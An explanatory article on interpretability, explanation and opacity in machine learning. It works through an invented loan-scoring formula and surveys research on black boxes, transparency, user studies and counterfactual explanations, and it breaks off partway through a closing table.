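# Interpretability, Explanation and Opacity in Machine Learning

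## What a black-box model is, and the two terms defined

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can comprehend a model or one of its decisions. Explanation is the exchange of information about a model or a decision with someone who has a stake in it, such as a developer or a person whose loan application a bank has turned down. The two often go together, and many writers use the terms loosely, but a person can comprehend a model without an explanation, or receive an explanation and still not comprehend the model. The difference matters most for black-box models, which turn inputs into outputs in a way that people either cannot see or cannot follow, a condition researchers call opacity.

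### A loan model with three weights

A model, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses the word, is any mathematical construct that takes in data and gives back an output. An invented example, simple enough to work through by hand, could serve a small lender:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

The lender approves every application that scores 2.0 or more and refuses the rest. The model's features, the measured properties of each applicant that it takes as input, are income, missed payments and years in the job. Its weights are 0.04, −0.5 and 0.1. Each weight sets how much one feature changes the score, and in which direction.

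Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 a year, has missed one payment and has spent three years in the same job. Income adds 1.6 to the score, the missed payment subtracts 0.5, and the three years in the job add 0.3. The total is 1.4, so the lender refuses the loan.

In a real system the weights would come from training. A computer program works through records of past loans, each listing the borrower's features and how the loan turned out. It starts with more or less arbitrary weights, compares the resulting predictions with the actual outcomes, shifts each weight a little to reduce the error, and repeats until further rounds bring almost no improvement. Nobody has to decide that a missed payment should lower the score by half a point. A person does choose the cut-off of 2.0, however, as Google's glossary stresses for thresholds of this kind. To lend more freely, a lender could lower the cut-off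 to 1.4 without changing any weights, and the applicant above would get the loan.

Classification means sorting inputs into categories. The loan model sorts applications into two classes, approved and refused, as a spam filter sorts email.

This model is easy to read because it is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by one weight and adds up the results. Anyone who has the formula can see that one missed payment lowers the score by as much as 12,500 of income or five years in a job raises it, and that this is the same for every applicant. They can also see that age and postcode play no direct part, and work out what would have changed the decision. Without the missed payment, the applicant would have scored 1.9 and still failed, while an income of 55 thousand would have brought the score to exactly 2.0.

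Scores of this type exist in practice. The German credit bureau SCHUFA describes its new score as a sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. SCHUFA says people can calculate it from their own data without statistical expertise.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. This step means that a feature no longer has one fixed effect. An extra thousand of income might raise one applicant's score and leave another's unchanged, depending on everything else in their applications.

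A network may also have millions of weights, and *Language Models* (2023), a guide for non-specialists, put the count for neural networks of its day as high as trillions. At one weight per second, a person would need about twelve days to read a million weights and more than thirty thousand years to read a trillion. Reading them would not help much anyway, because although each weight is an ordinary number that a developer can print out, usually no single weight represents the effect of a missed payment. *Language Models* traces the black-box metaphor to the fact that people can inspect a network's numerical calculations but cannot explain its behaviour by pointing to them.

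### Hidden models and complex models

"Black box" is also commonly used for a model of any size whose internals are inaccessible to outsiders. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary functions. Brent Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes models whose internals an observer can't access from those whose internals are fully accessible but too complex for the observer to interpret.

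The loan model becomes a black box if the lender keeps the formula secret. It still has only three weights, but a refused applicant doesn't know what they are. Publishing the formula would solve that problem. Publishing a network with millions of weights would end the secrecy, but most readers would understand little more than before. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) restates Rudin's point in terms of who is affected: complexity makes a model opaque to everyone, whereas secrecy makes it opaque only to people without access.

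Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested after release. She cites evidence that the function inside COMPAS is not especially complicated, but outsiders cannot check it because its owner treats it as proprietary. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to weigh that themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. If they had the formula, they could see at once that the factor was missing.

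An outside investigator may have more to work with when a model is complex but public than when it is simple but secret. Rudin notes that people at least know which variables a public model uses and what general form it has, and can try to analyse it piece by piece, whereas they may not even be able to run test cases on a secret one. The wish to keep a model secret can also encourage complexity. A competitor could easily reconstruct a very simple secret model from its outputs, so a company that sells predictions has a reason to make its model more complicated than the task requires.

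SCHUFA's history shows that it can be hard to say whether a hidden model has become open, because a published formula makes only one score readable and a company may be running others alongside it. Critics had long called SCHUFA's score a "Blackbox", according to *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026) by the German news channel ntv. The new points system was supposed to end that complaint in March 2026, but by September ntv's *Bericht* (2026) was describing further SCHUFA scores that consumers cannot see. The following month, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases about how much SCHUFA had to tell people about its scoring method and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

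### The two definitions

The definitions that open this section come from *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), which compares what machine-learning researchers call explanations with what philosophers and social scientists mean by the word. Interpretability is the "degree of human comprehensibility" of a given black-box model or decision. A model with low interpretability is opaque in the sense the paper quotes from the researcher Jenna Burrell, which is that someone who receives its output seldom has any concrete idea how or why the inputs led to it. Explanation covers "numerous ways of exchanging information about a phenomenon" with different stakeholders, where the phenomenon is either how a model works or the rationale and criteria behind one of its decisions.

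Mittelstadt and colleagues (2019) credit both ideas partly to Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, described two complementary ways to make people trust automated systems. The first is to design the system so that, when it generates a decision, it takes into account how well a person could understand that decision in context. Miller observed that people often call this interpretability or explainability. The second is for someone or something to explicitly explain the decision to people, and he kept the word "explanation" for this. Mittelstadt and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, though they apply interpretability to whole models as well as to single decisions. They also follow Miller in treating "explainability" as another name for interpretability, which causes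 some confusion because the word sounds as if it refers to explanation.

On these definitions, interpretability is a property that a model has to a greater or lesser degree for a given person, whether or not anyone explains the model to them. Explanation is the act of giving someone information for some purpose, and it can be done well or badly.

A clerk at the lender's office has a copy of the loan formula. The clerk can recompute any applicant's score, spot arithmetic mistakes and predict the decision on a future application. The clerk understands the model about as fully as a person can, even though nobody has explained anything to them.

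The refused applicant is in the opposite position. The lender sends a letter that gives low income and a missed payment as the reasons, and adds that an income of 55 thousand would have been enough. The letter is accurate, and it is an explanation. But it doesn't tell the applicant that years in the job also counted, how much the missed payment mattered, or how a neighbour with different figures would fare. The formula is simple, but the applicant still does not know it. The lender could have sent the same letter about a decision made by a network with millions of weights.

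Handing over the model does not automatically count as explaining it, either. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its judgment on this point in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the company responsible for such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. Merely communicating an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result, as the line about an income of 55 thousand does in the lender's letter.

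Most customers would probably be satisfied with the three-weight formula if it came with a sentence of instructions, since the easier a model is to comprehend, the less explanation it needs. *GFGE* (2026), which attempts to put explanation methods into one framework, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, whether a model or an account of a model. An analyst has to interpret a model before explaining it, and the recipient then has to interpret the explanation. Interpreting and explaining are therefore different roles in one exchange, and the same system can be involved in both.

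Mittelstadt warns in his chapter that the field has no broadly agreed definitions of interpretability, explanation and related terms, and that the conventions he adopts may contradict other work.

### Who needs to understand a model

Mittelstadt accepts that knowing how a model reached its output may be irrelevant if errors have minor consequences or if accurate prediction is all that anyone wants. It does matter in decisions about loans, jobs and parole, where the people involved want to know different things.

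Mittelstadt and colleagues list questions that developers ask, including whether the system works as intended and whether it complies with equality law. A developer who could read the loan formula would notice immediately if training had given missed payments a positive weight, so that defaulters scored higher. In a large network, the same fault could go unnoticed until the lender lost money. Applicants are more likely to ask whether the lender is treating them fairly and what they could do differently next time. They can get a useful answer to the second question without seeing the model's weights. The first is harder to answer, since fairness also depends on how the model treats other people.

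Regulators may need both comprehension and explanation. To audit a lender, they have to establish how its model behaves across many applicants, and they may also have to judge whether the reasons the lender gives to individuals are adequate. In Britain, the data protection regulator (the ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute have published *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which advises organisations on how to explain such decisions to the individuals they affect. The guidance has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

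Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Mittelstadt mentions that it could expose commercial secrets and help applicants manipulate the system. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the customer may see.

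## Interpretability as a degree of human comprehension

Anyone who applies Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition of interpretability to a particular model must decide how much comprehension is enough, whose comprehension counts, and whether to judge the whole model or only one decision. Two people who decide these points differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

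### How much, by whom, and of what

If the lender expands its three-weight formula to thirty features, a clerk can still compute a score by hand in a few minutes but will struggle to keep the whole formula in mind. With three thousand features, scoring one applicant would take the clerk a full working day. The type of arithmetic stays the same, and no single added feature makes a readable model unreadable. Sorting models into interpretable ones and black boxes therefore requires choosing a cut-off, much as the lender chose 2.0.

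Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, treats the degree of interpretability as how well a particular reader, whom he calls the judge, can understand the way a model reaches its decisions on a given task by looking only at the model. Two judges may understand the same model in completely different ways, and their preferences also play a part, so Leblanc concludes that interpretability is an opinion. That seems too strong. The loan formula's comprehensibility depends on who is reading it, but it is still a fact whether this clerk can work out tomorrow's decisions from it, and anyone can check by asking the clerk to try.

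How interpretable a model is depends on the reader's available time as well as their skill. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that someone making a decision at a patient's bedside has to understand a model's output quickly, while a scientist studying a large data set may have hours or days. A model that takes forty minutes to work through could suit the scientist but be useless at the bedside, even if the same person did both jobs.

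Doshi-Velez and Kim also separate global interpretability, which is knowing what patterns a model follows in general, from local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for a specific decision. A decision tree can be locally interpretable without being globally interpretable. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and gives an output at the end of each path. A tree that asks twenty questions in a row can have more than a million endpoints. Nobody can take in that many, so an auditor looking for bias across every possible applicant could reasonably call the tree opaque. But each decision depends on only twenty answers, which would fit in a one-page letter to the applicant.

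Even single decisions become hard to follow when a model combines many trees. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a model that predicts household income from survey answers using 500 trees, each six questions deep. Written out as rules, the model takes up 32,000 sentences. Each tree is readable on its own, but a single prediction uses all 500 and can involve up to 3,000 answers.

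### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and the philosopher Maya Krishnan later argued that the word has no precise meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to replace the term with narrower ideas. He distinguished post-hoc explanations, which can be informative without showing how a model works, from "transparency", a person's understanding of the mechanism itself. Transparency can apply to the entire model, its individual parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

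Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to make a prediction. A person could easily do this with the loan formula. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a decision tree can be much larger than the path any one input takes through it, which suggests two versions of the test, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

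This leads to Lipton's best-known argument, that no type of model is interpretable in itself. Researchers often prefer linear models and decision trees to neural networks because they consider them interpretable, but he argues that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. A network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output has only nine numbers to learn, and a person with a calculator can run it in a minute or two. A linear model with 10,000 features would take more than a day of nonstop work at ten seconds per multiplication.

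The argument is sound for simulatability, but it hardly applies to the networks people actually use, which are far larger. It is also weaker for the transparency of individual parts, which Lipton calls decomposability. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might correspond to all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The huge linear model can meet this standard because each of its 10,000 weights belongs to one feature, whereas the numbers inside the tiny network may have no intuitive meaning.

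Decomposability also requires that the inputs mean something to the reader. If the lender replaced "missed payments" with "feature 17", the clerk could still compute every score but would not know what the applicant had done wrong.

Lipton warns against trusting this kind of transparency too readily, because a weight that looks intuitive can depend heavily on which other features the model includes. His example is a model of flu risk. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how this can happen:

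| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| 1,000 younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in each age group. But older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so flu is more common among vaccinated people overall. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature would give it a weight of plus 2.6 percentage points. If the developer adds a feature for old age and retrains the model on the same people, the weight on vaccination becomes minus 5.5 points. Someone could understand the first model correctly and still wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

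Lipton's remaining kind of transparency concerns the training algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians understand how the error changes as the weights change, and can prove that training reaches a unique solution even on unseen data. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no such guarantee, and that researchers did not understand how its training procedures worked. A guarantee about training doesn't make the trained model readable, since the linear model with 10,000 features has one and still takes more than a day to work through.

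### How researchers test comprehension

Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that most claims of interpretability rested on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how closely they resemble actual use.

In application-grounded evaluation, researchers have the system's intended users do their real task, or part of it, with the system. For example, doctors might use it to make diagnoses while researchers measure whether the doctors catch more errors. This method provides the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay participants and the task with a simpler one that keeps its essential features, which allows larger samples. Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no participants. Researchers pick a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree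 or the number of nonzero weights, and score models on it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies for human comprehension most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that these proxies track it. That condition is hard to meet. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares how well people understand decision trees and weighted sums, notes that earlier studies disagreed about which is more helpful.

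A common human-grounded test measures how well people can predict a model's behavior. In forward simulation, participants see an input, along with the model or an explanation of it, and predict the output. Counterfactual simulation has two versions. Doshi-Velez and Kim have participants say what would need to change for the model to give a different, desired output, such as how much income a refused applicant would have needed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, change the input and have participants predict the new output.

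Participants must predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Someone who knows birds could score highly on a good bird classifier just by naming the bird, without understanding the classifier. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by balancing cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of a bird classifier, records separately whether participants identify the bird and whether they foresee the model's mistake, so a participant can succeed at one and fail at the other.

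Researchers who run these tests often call the result simulatability, which changes Lipton's meaning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. By that definition, a network with a trillion weights could score well even though nobody could step through its calculations.

### The apartment-price experiments

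*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) remains one of the most careful tests of whether a readable model helps the people who use it. The team recruited 3,800 people for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. They treat interpretability as something nobody can adjust or measure directly, so researchers can only vary features of a model that might affect it and see what people are able to do.

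In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a linear model, each with a different combination of two or eight features and visible or hidden weights. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, described by the same eight features, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test.

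The two-feature model was about as simple as the loan formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After practicing on ten apartments, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-feature model's weights predicted its outputs best, by a statistically significant margin (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). People who could see all eight weights did worse than the other three groups, including those who saw no weights. The lender's clerk might have managed eight weights with a calculator, but for members of the public working through a series of apartments on a screen, seeing all the weights seems to have made the model harder to follow.

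Understanding the model better did not help participants use it better. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by accepting the model's prediction than by adjusting it. Yet participants who saw the simple model with visible weights stayed no closer to its predictions than those who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights (p = 0.5).

The researchers also included an apartment that the model was bound to overprice, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives about $1.5 million, including more than $1 million for the bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not (p = 0.003), even though seeing the weights could have helped them notice the problem. The same thing happened when 750 new participants repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high.

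Two further experiments suggest why. When 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the last experiment, with 800 people, the disadvantage returned, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that displaying the weights overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment.

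The researchers could read the model's $350,000 weight on bathrooms, so they knew it would overprice an apartment with too many of them, and they built their test around this fault. The visible formula helped people who were looking for the model's faults, although it distracted those who were trying to price apartments. The study covers only one model and one task, and its participants were lay people. Estate agents might have reacted differently.

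### Prediction studies from 2026

In two newer studies, participants received explanations of a model rather than the model itself. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), prior knowledge could not help the 200 participants. They saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. There was no AI, and the researchers had built the lines so that a peak at one spot meant A and a dip there meant B. The spot moved from line to line, among other peaks and dips that meant nothing. A coloured overlay marked the region that supposedly mattered. For some participants it covered the right region exactly, and for others the researchers had shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it fell on that region.

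Participants practised on twenty lines with feedback and then predicted twenty more without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct. Those with a fully correct overlay averaged 69 per cent, and the other groups averaged 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent. In the group with the fully correct overlay, 23 of the 51 people got at least sixteen of the twenty right, while many others stayed near chance. Everyone in that group had the same accurate information about the same simple rule, but they understood it to very different degrees.

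Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern. Of the 23 participants who predicted well, 12 described the real rule, nine described a wrong one and two said they had found none. Some may have understood more than they could put into words, since the lines were abstract and the answers were short. But the result makes it risky to treat good predictions as proof that someone knows how a model works.

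People's own reports of how well they understand a model are a worse guide. Among participants whose overlay was only 55 per cent correct, and who predicted little better than a coin toss, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar gap with a real system. In that study, 28 people saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?", and predicted again after seeing GPT-4's own explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

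Hong and Roth consider this a modest improvement. With so few participants, a gain of two percentage points is weak evidence that comprehension improved, and the jump in confidence is much clearer. Participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. It could mislead them when it was persuasive but irrelevant to the change.

Because experiments with people are slow and hard to scale, some researchers now have language models make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth also tried this, and explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The comparison with people is rough because the language models answered more questions. On the questions both had answered, the language model's prediction matched the human participant's only about 60 per cent of the time.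 *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* adds that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation. Its score is then weak evidence of whether the explanation would help a person.

### A formal definition

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing definitions of interpretability are too informal to use for testing whether a model is interpretable or for building one that is. The paper proposes four conditions that a model must meet to be interpretable to a particular user. It calls them symmetries because each describes something that stays the same when something else changes.

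The central condition for interpretability is that the user can form a mental model that gives the same answers as the real one. For example, a lender can run a loan application through a formula and tell the applicant the result in plain words. The applicant can also describe the application in their own terms, such as "good salary, one missed payment", and work out the result in their head. If both methods give the same answer for every possible application, the formula meets the condition for that applicant.

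Barbiero and colleagues consider this ability to predict outputs necessary but not sufficient for interpretability, and the other three conditions address problems that it leaves open. One problem is that nobody can check every input. There are 2^100 possible 10 × 10 images made of black and white pixels, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. The model should therefore work from a much smaller summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output and drops the rest. If the output depended only on whether each of five shapes was present, there would be 32 cases to check.

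The same word may also refer to different things in the model than it does for the user. Anything the model classifies as "red" should be something the user would call red. Barbiero and colleagues compare this to translation, where "black" can become "noir" in French because both words pick out the same objects, but it cannot become "un".

Finally, predicting a model's answers correctly does not show that the user understands what goes on inside it. If income and postcode go together in every case an applicant has seen, the applicant might predict a lender's decisions perfectly from income even though the model uses postcode. Something similar may have happened to the nine people in Baer and colleagues' study who predicted well but described the wrong pattern. Barbiero and colleagues therefore require the model to have a structure that the user can reason with.

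One example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that tends to answer yes when exactly one of them is yes. Suppose its score is 2 in that case and −2 when neither or both inputs are yes, and that a positive score makes yes the more likely answer. A student who can think only in weighted sums starts from −2 and adds 4 for each yes. This works until both inputs are yes, when the student gets 6 instead of −2. No weighted sum gives the right score in every case. A researcher who can also use a correction that applies only when both inputs are yes subtracts 8 in that case and gets every score right. The model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student, although both have the same facts about it.

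Some people hold that users and tasks differ too much for a universal mathematical definition of interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions already refer to a particular user, so the definition can stay fixed while what counts as interpretable varies. The definition is hard to apply in practice, because they take the range of mental models available to the user as given. Nobody has such a list for a real loan applicant, and finding out what an applicant can reason with would take an experiment like the one Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran.

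*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different team, gives the user limited time and computing power as well as a fixed vocabulary. A rule that joins a thousand conditions with "and" could be precise and use only familiar words, yet no person could process it. But the user in this version can be an expert, a group of people or another AI system, and a computer could easily process the rule.

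## Explanation as information exchanged with stakeholders

An explanation requires at least two parties, one who has information about the model and one who wants it. The right information depends on who is asking and what they plan to do with it.

### The parts of an explanation

The lender's letter to the refused applicant has the five parts that any explanation has. The lender is the explainer and the applicant is the recipient. The question is why the lender refused the loan. The content is that low income and a missed payment counted against the applicant, and that an income of 55 thousand would have been enough. The purpose might be to help the applicant succeed next time, to comply with the law or to prevent a complaint.

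A good explanation can fail when the audience or the question changes. The same letter would be useless to a developer who wants to know why the model keeps approving people who later default. Sending it would be evasive if the applicant had asked whether the lender treats women and men alike.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe explanation as an interactive process that should leave the recipient with understanding, and they argue that this depends on what the recipient already knows. They borrow a distinction between functional and structural understanding and illustrate it with a light switch. Functional understanding is knowing that flipping the switch turns on the bulb. Structural understanding is knowing that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament, and being able to apply this to other circuits. A loan applicant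 may need only functional understanding, while a developer who has to repair the model needs structural understanding.

Sokol and Flach also describe a tension between how widely an explanation applies and how accurately it fits one case. Applicants who are told "Higher incomes help" learn something true of all of them, but not how much more they would have to earn. If one applicant is told "An income of 55 thousand would have been enough", that figure is exact for them but doesn't help other applicants.

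### Complete and partial explanations

Philosophers distinguish full, or scientific, explanations from everyday ones. A full explanation covers the whole causal chain behind an event and shows why the event had to happen, while an everyday explanation covers only part of the chain. A full explanation of the refusal would have to include the past loans in the training data, the procedure that turned them into weights, the manager's decision to set the cut-off at 2.0, whatever led the applicant to miss a payment, and the general laws that connect these.

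Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that people rarely if ever give full explanations in practice, and that those who call for explainable AI want everyday explanations of how a particular model works or why it made a particular decision. To give one, an explainer needs to know at most how the variables in that model are causally related, and doesn't need any general laws.

Whether an omission is a fault therefore depends on what the recipient needs the explanation for. The lender's letter leaves out years in the job, which is a serious omission if the applicant is deciding whether to change employers but harmless if they only want to know what salary to aim for.

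### How people explain things to each other

Miller's survey identified three main features of everyday explanations. Mittelstadt and colleagues use them as a standard for explanations of AI.

The first is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. Suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour who also earns 40 thousand and has missed one payment, but has been in the same job for ten years. The neighbour scores 2.1 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks "Why me and not my neighbour?", the answer is the neighbour's seven extra years in the job. The applicant also has a friend with one missed payment and three years in the job who earns 56 thousand, scores 2.04 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks about the friend, the answer is the friend's higher income.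 The refusal and the formula are the same in both cases, but the two correct answers cite different factors.

The philosopher Peter Lipton stated this as a rule. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Even the phrase "low income" in the lender's letter implicitly relies on such a comparison. Income added 1.6 points to the applicant's score, more than anything else did, so it counts as a reason for the refusal only by comparison with people who earn more.

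Miller found evidence that people prefer contrastive explanations for their own sake, not merely because the alternatives are long and complicated. People are also more likely to ask for an explanation when something seems abnormal, including when it breaks a social or ethical norm. A loan applicant with a good salary and a clean record would almost certainly ask why the lender refused, while one with a long history of unpaid debts might not.

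Explanations are also selective, in that people pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. The refusal depended on the lender's cut-off and on the defaults of past borrowers, but the lender mentions neither in the letter, and few applicants would expect it to. The cause with the largest numerical effect is not always the best one to pick, because a useful explanation has to give the recipient new information that bears on their question. An applicant who remembers the missed payment learns little from being reminded of it.

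Finally, explanations are social. The explainer adjusts them to what the recipient believes and can understand, and the two may go back and forth several times. Suppose the applicant calls the lender and insists they have never missed a payment. The clerk replies that a phone bill from last spring was paid two months late. The applicant asks whether paying late counts as missing a payment, and then how long the bill will stay on file. The lender could not have answered these questions in a standard letter, because each arose from the previous answer.

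The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive. Even if they are, he argues, traditional theories of explanation can accommodate this, so focusing on contrasts is interesting but unnecessary. His argument might apply to the loan model as follows. The model has only two outcomes, so asking why the lender refused rather than approved is the same as asking why it refused. The question about the neighbour could likewise become an ordinary question about one complicated fact, that the lender refused the applicant and approved the neighbour.

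Ruben may well be right about what an explanation is, but his objection does not affect Miller's evidence about what people ask for, and a lender that writes to applicants needs to know what they are asking. Mittelstadt and colleagues leave the philosophical dispute open. They point out that an answer about one case is easier to produce than a complete account of a model, which is a practical reason to favour contrastive explanations.

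### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Explaining a decision means telling someone how it came about, while justifying it means giving them reasons to accept it. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that research on explainable AI rarely defines justification or relates it to explanation. They mention one exception, by the computer scientists Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown, who treat an explanation as an answer to how the system arrived at its prediction and a justification as an answer to why anyone should believe the prediction is correct.

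"Your income was 15 thousand too low" explains why a loan was refused. To justify the refusal, the lender would need evidence that people with the applicant's income and payment history often fail to repay. It would also have to defend using those grounds to refuse someone who might have repaid. Meeting the first requirement, which concerns accuracy, does not guarantee meeting the second, which is ethical. A model could predict defaults very well from people's postcodes, and many people would still object to a lender using it.

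Biran and McKeown suggest that a satisfactory explanation also serves as a justification if the recipient has enough expertise. This is plausible for accuracy, since a credit analyst who learns that a score rests on income and missed payments can judge whether those are sensible predictors. But the analyst's expertise doesn't settle whether the lender's policy is fair, and Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the view that society may have to resolve such disagreements through democratic processes.

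A good explanation can also undermine the justification for a decision. If a lender truthfully tells an applicant that it refused the loan because of their postcode, the applicant understands the decision better and has more reason to challenge it. The three researchers therefore want explanations that allow people to argue about whether a decision was justified. They cite research on conversation that treats everyday explanation as partly a form of argument, in which people offer causes and defend their claims about them.

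### What different stakeholders ask

Four people with an interest in the loan model might ask the following questions:

| Stakeholder | Question | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model keep approving people who default? | The weights, and the training records that resemble the failed loans |
| Operator, such as a loan officer | Should I overrule this refusal? | What the model leaves out, and the types of applicant for whom its predictions are unreliable |
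| Auditor | Does the lender refuse women more often than men with the same repayment record? | Decisions on thousands of applicants, broken down by group |
| Affected person | Why was I refused, and what would have changed the result? | The data the lender used about them, and a change that would have led to approval |

An answer to one of these questions may be useless for answering another. The auditor learns almost nothing about the treatment of women from knowing that one applicant needed an income of 55 thousand. The applicant can't do much with a table of refusal rates, although seeing it might lead them to complain.

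The operator's question is easy to overlook because an operator, such as a loan officer, neither builds the model nor is subject to its decisions. Judges who use COMPAS are also operators, and they have to allow for a factor that the model leaves out. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on a simplified account of a model needs to know where the account is accurate, where it breaks down and where nobody has checked.

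They also list purposes that explanations serve, including legal compliance, debugging, helping professionals learn from a system, and building trust. Trust is the most troublesome of these because an applicant may trust a lender more after reading a worthless explanation, while a developer who uses an explanation to fix a bug soon finds out whether it was any good. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

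### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells the recipient about a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. The line about an income of 55 thousand is one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way to compute such explanations automatically in 2018, and Mittelstadt and colleagues give the formula:

arg min over c, max over λ, of λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

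The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the original input. For the refused applicant, it consists of an income of 40 thousand, one missed payment and three years in the job.
- c is the counterfactual, a changed version of x that the computer is looking for.
- f is the model, so f(c) is the score that the model gives to c.
- T is the target output. Here it is 2.0, the lowest score that gets a loan.
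- d(c, x) is the distance between c and x, a number that grows as the changes get bigger.
- λ, the Greek letter lambda, is a positive number that sets how heavily the search penalises a c whose score misses the target.
- "arg min over c" means the c that makes the whole expression as small as possible.

The first term is zero when c scores 2.0 and grows as the score moves away from it in either direction. The second term grows as c moves away from the applicant's real data. Together they favour a small change that reaches the target.

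To compute a distance, someone has to decide how a change in income compares with a change in years. Suppose the lender counts 10 thousand of income, or three years in a job, as one unit of distance. It holds the missed payment fixed, because the applicant can't undo it. With a small λ, missing the target costs little, so the search barely moves or stays put. As λ rises, the best answer gets closer to the target:

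| λ | Income in the best counterfactual (thousands) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 51.9 | 1.88 |
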